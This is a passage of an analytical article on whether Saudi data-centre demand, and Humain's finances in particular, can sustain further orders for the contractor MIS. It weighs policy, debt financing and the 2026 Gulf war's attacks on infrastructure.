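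The aim is harder to meet after 2028. For a 20% share to give MIS 60 to 90 MW a year, its customers and their rivals would together have to order 300 to 450 MW a year. That is two to three times the pace in the consultancy's forecast and well above recent growth in Saudi capacity, which totalled about 400 MW between 2021 and early 2026.

To meet its target of 3 GW by 2030, Humain must add about 750 MW a year. MIS could reach its 20% even if Humain added only half that much. MIS shareholders therefore need the market to grow much faster than Alvarez & Marsal forecast, but not as fast as Humain has promised.

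### The case for steady demand

There are good reasons to expect demand for Saudi data centres to grow. Government policy favours cloud computing, and data protection laws encourage organisations to keep their data in the country. Foreign cloud companies increasingly rent space in new markets instead of building their own. Saudi Arabia has about 12 watts of data centre capacity per person, while the United Arab Emirates and the United States have around 50, Alvarez & Marsal calculate. (The consultancy sells advice on raising money for such projects, so it has a commercial interest in making the opportunity look large.)

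Humain also has customers. Its Nvidia cloud was more than 90% full in September, with the Saudi Ministry of Commerce among the users, but this is weak evidence of demand because a few customers could fill the cloud's 1.1 MW. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Adobe is moving some of its AI work to Humain's computers. The 50 MW that Humain plans for an unnamed American client, reported by The National, is much more significant. Nebius, another cloud company, may take up to 50 MW at Oxagon.

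Humain plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion, which will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the country. Soliman described this to Hancock as "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". Companies that used the data centres would help fill them, but would pay part of their rent with money Humain had invested in them.

MIS could also win work from customers other than Humain. By 2028 it should have built more data centre capacity than almost any other Saudi contractor, which would help it win contracts from private developers and foreign companies. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is investing $5.3 billion in Saudi data centres. The PIF's strategy for 2026 to 2030 includes expanding opportunities for private companies, so the fund plans for a local industry to grow around state orders.

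### One customer and a tighter budget

Humain's finances are one reason to doubt that it can keep ordering data centres. The PIF has told its companies that they "must reduce their draw on the sovereign", Kurt Davis of Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock. Much of Humain's new money has so far come from elsewhere in the Saudi state, through Aramco and the National Infrastructure Fund. That reduces the burden on the PIF but does little to reduce Humain's dependence on public money.

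Humain's larger targets would require far more money than it has. At the international benchmark, building 3 GW of data centres would cost $33 billion to $42 billion, excluding computers. Aramco's $2.6 billion would cover less than a tenth of that. Partners such as DataVolt and AirTrunk would pay for part of the construction, but Humain would then owe them rent.

Banks lend to these partners largely because Humain has agreed to be their tenant. DataVolt expected banks to cover about three quarters of the roughly $500 million cost of its Riyadh site once Humain had signed up. Each lease makes another data centre possible, but also adds to what Humain has to pay every year, whether or not it finds customers for the computers.

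Alvarez & Marsal estimate that Saudi Arabia would need $14 billion to $32 billion of debt to have half of its announced data centre capacity running by 2030. Saudi banks would probably be unwilling to lend the upper figure on their own, according to Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026). Data centres also compete for loans with $100 billion to $150 billion of other Saudi projects.

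If Humain ran short of money, it would probably keep funding the projects already under construction, since a half-finished data centre earns nothing. The existing MIS contract therefore looks fairly safe, but further orders are much less certain. Humain could postpone them without breaking any agreement, and MIS has no other customer that could place orders as large.

### The war

The war between the United States and Iran has already damaged data centres in the Gulf. In early March 2026, drones hit two AWS centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS moved customers' work to other regions and warned that repairs would take a long time. According to Hancock, this was the first military attack to disrupt the data centres of a major American technology company.

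Investors soon returned. Five months later the private equity firm KKR set aside part of a new infrastructure fund for technology projects in the Gulf, Semafor reported. Humain said in early September that its plans were still on schedule.

Both signs of confidence came before the worst attacks on Saudi Arabia. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen, broke a four-year truce in July, and in October they struck Riyadh's international airport and an administrative building at Aramco's headquarters, MEED reported. On 21 October an attack on Dammam's airport killed two people. Humain chose Riyadh and Dammam for its first data centres.

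None of the reported targets in Saudi Arabia was a data centre, and Humain has kept signing agreements. It announced the Nvidia expansion the day after the Dammam attack, and Aramco completed its investment less than two weeks later. But foreign customers have more choice than the Saudi state about where to put their computers. If they decided the country was too dangerous, Humain would lose the demand that would most reduce its reliance on public money.

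The effect on the state's budget is harder to judge. The price of oil rose above $112 a barrel on 22 October, so Saudi Arabia earns more from each barrel it sells. But the fighting has also disrupted exports. Houthi missiles hit Aramco's main pipeline to the Red Sea in September, and the company resumed exports through it only at the start of October. Aramco, whose cash Humain is counting on, has therefore lost sales and must pay for repairs.

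### State spending and private fortunes

Very little of the Al Moammar brothers' fortune is money the state has paid them, although Bloomberg's account of private fortunes made from state spending on technology fairly describes where MIS's orders come from. Most of their shares' gain in 2026 came from investors who expected the state to keep spending, so the fortune is more sensitive to Humain's plans than MIS's revenue is. If Humain announced that it would order nothing more, MIS would still have work until early 2028, but its shares would probably fall the same day.
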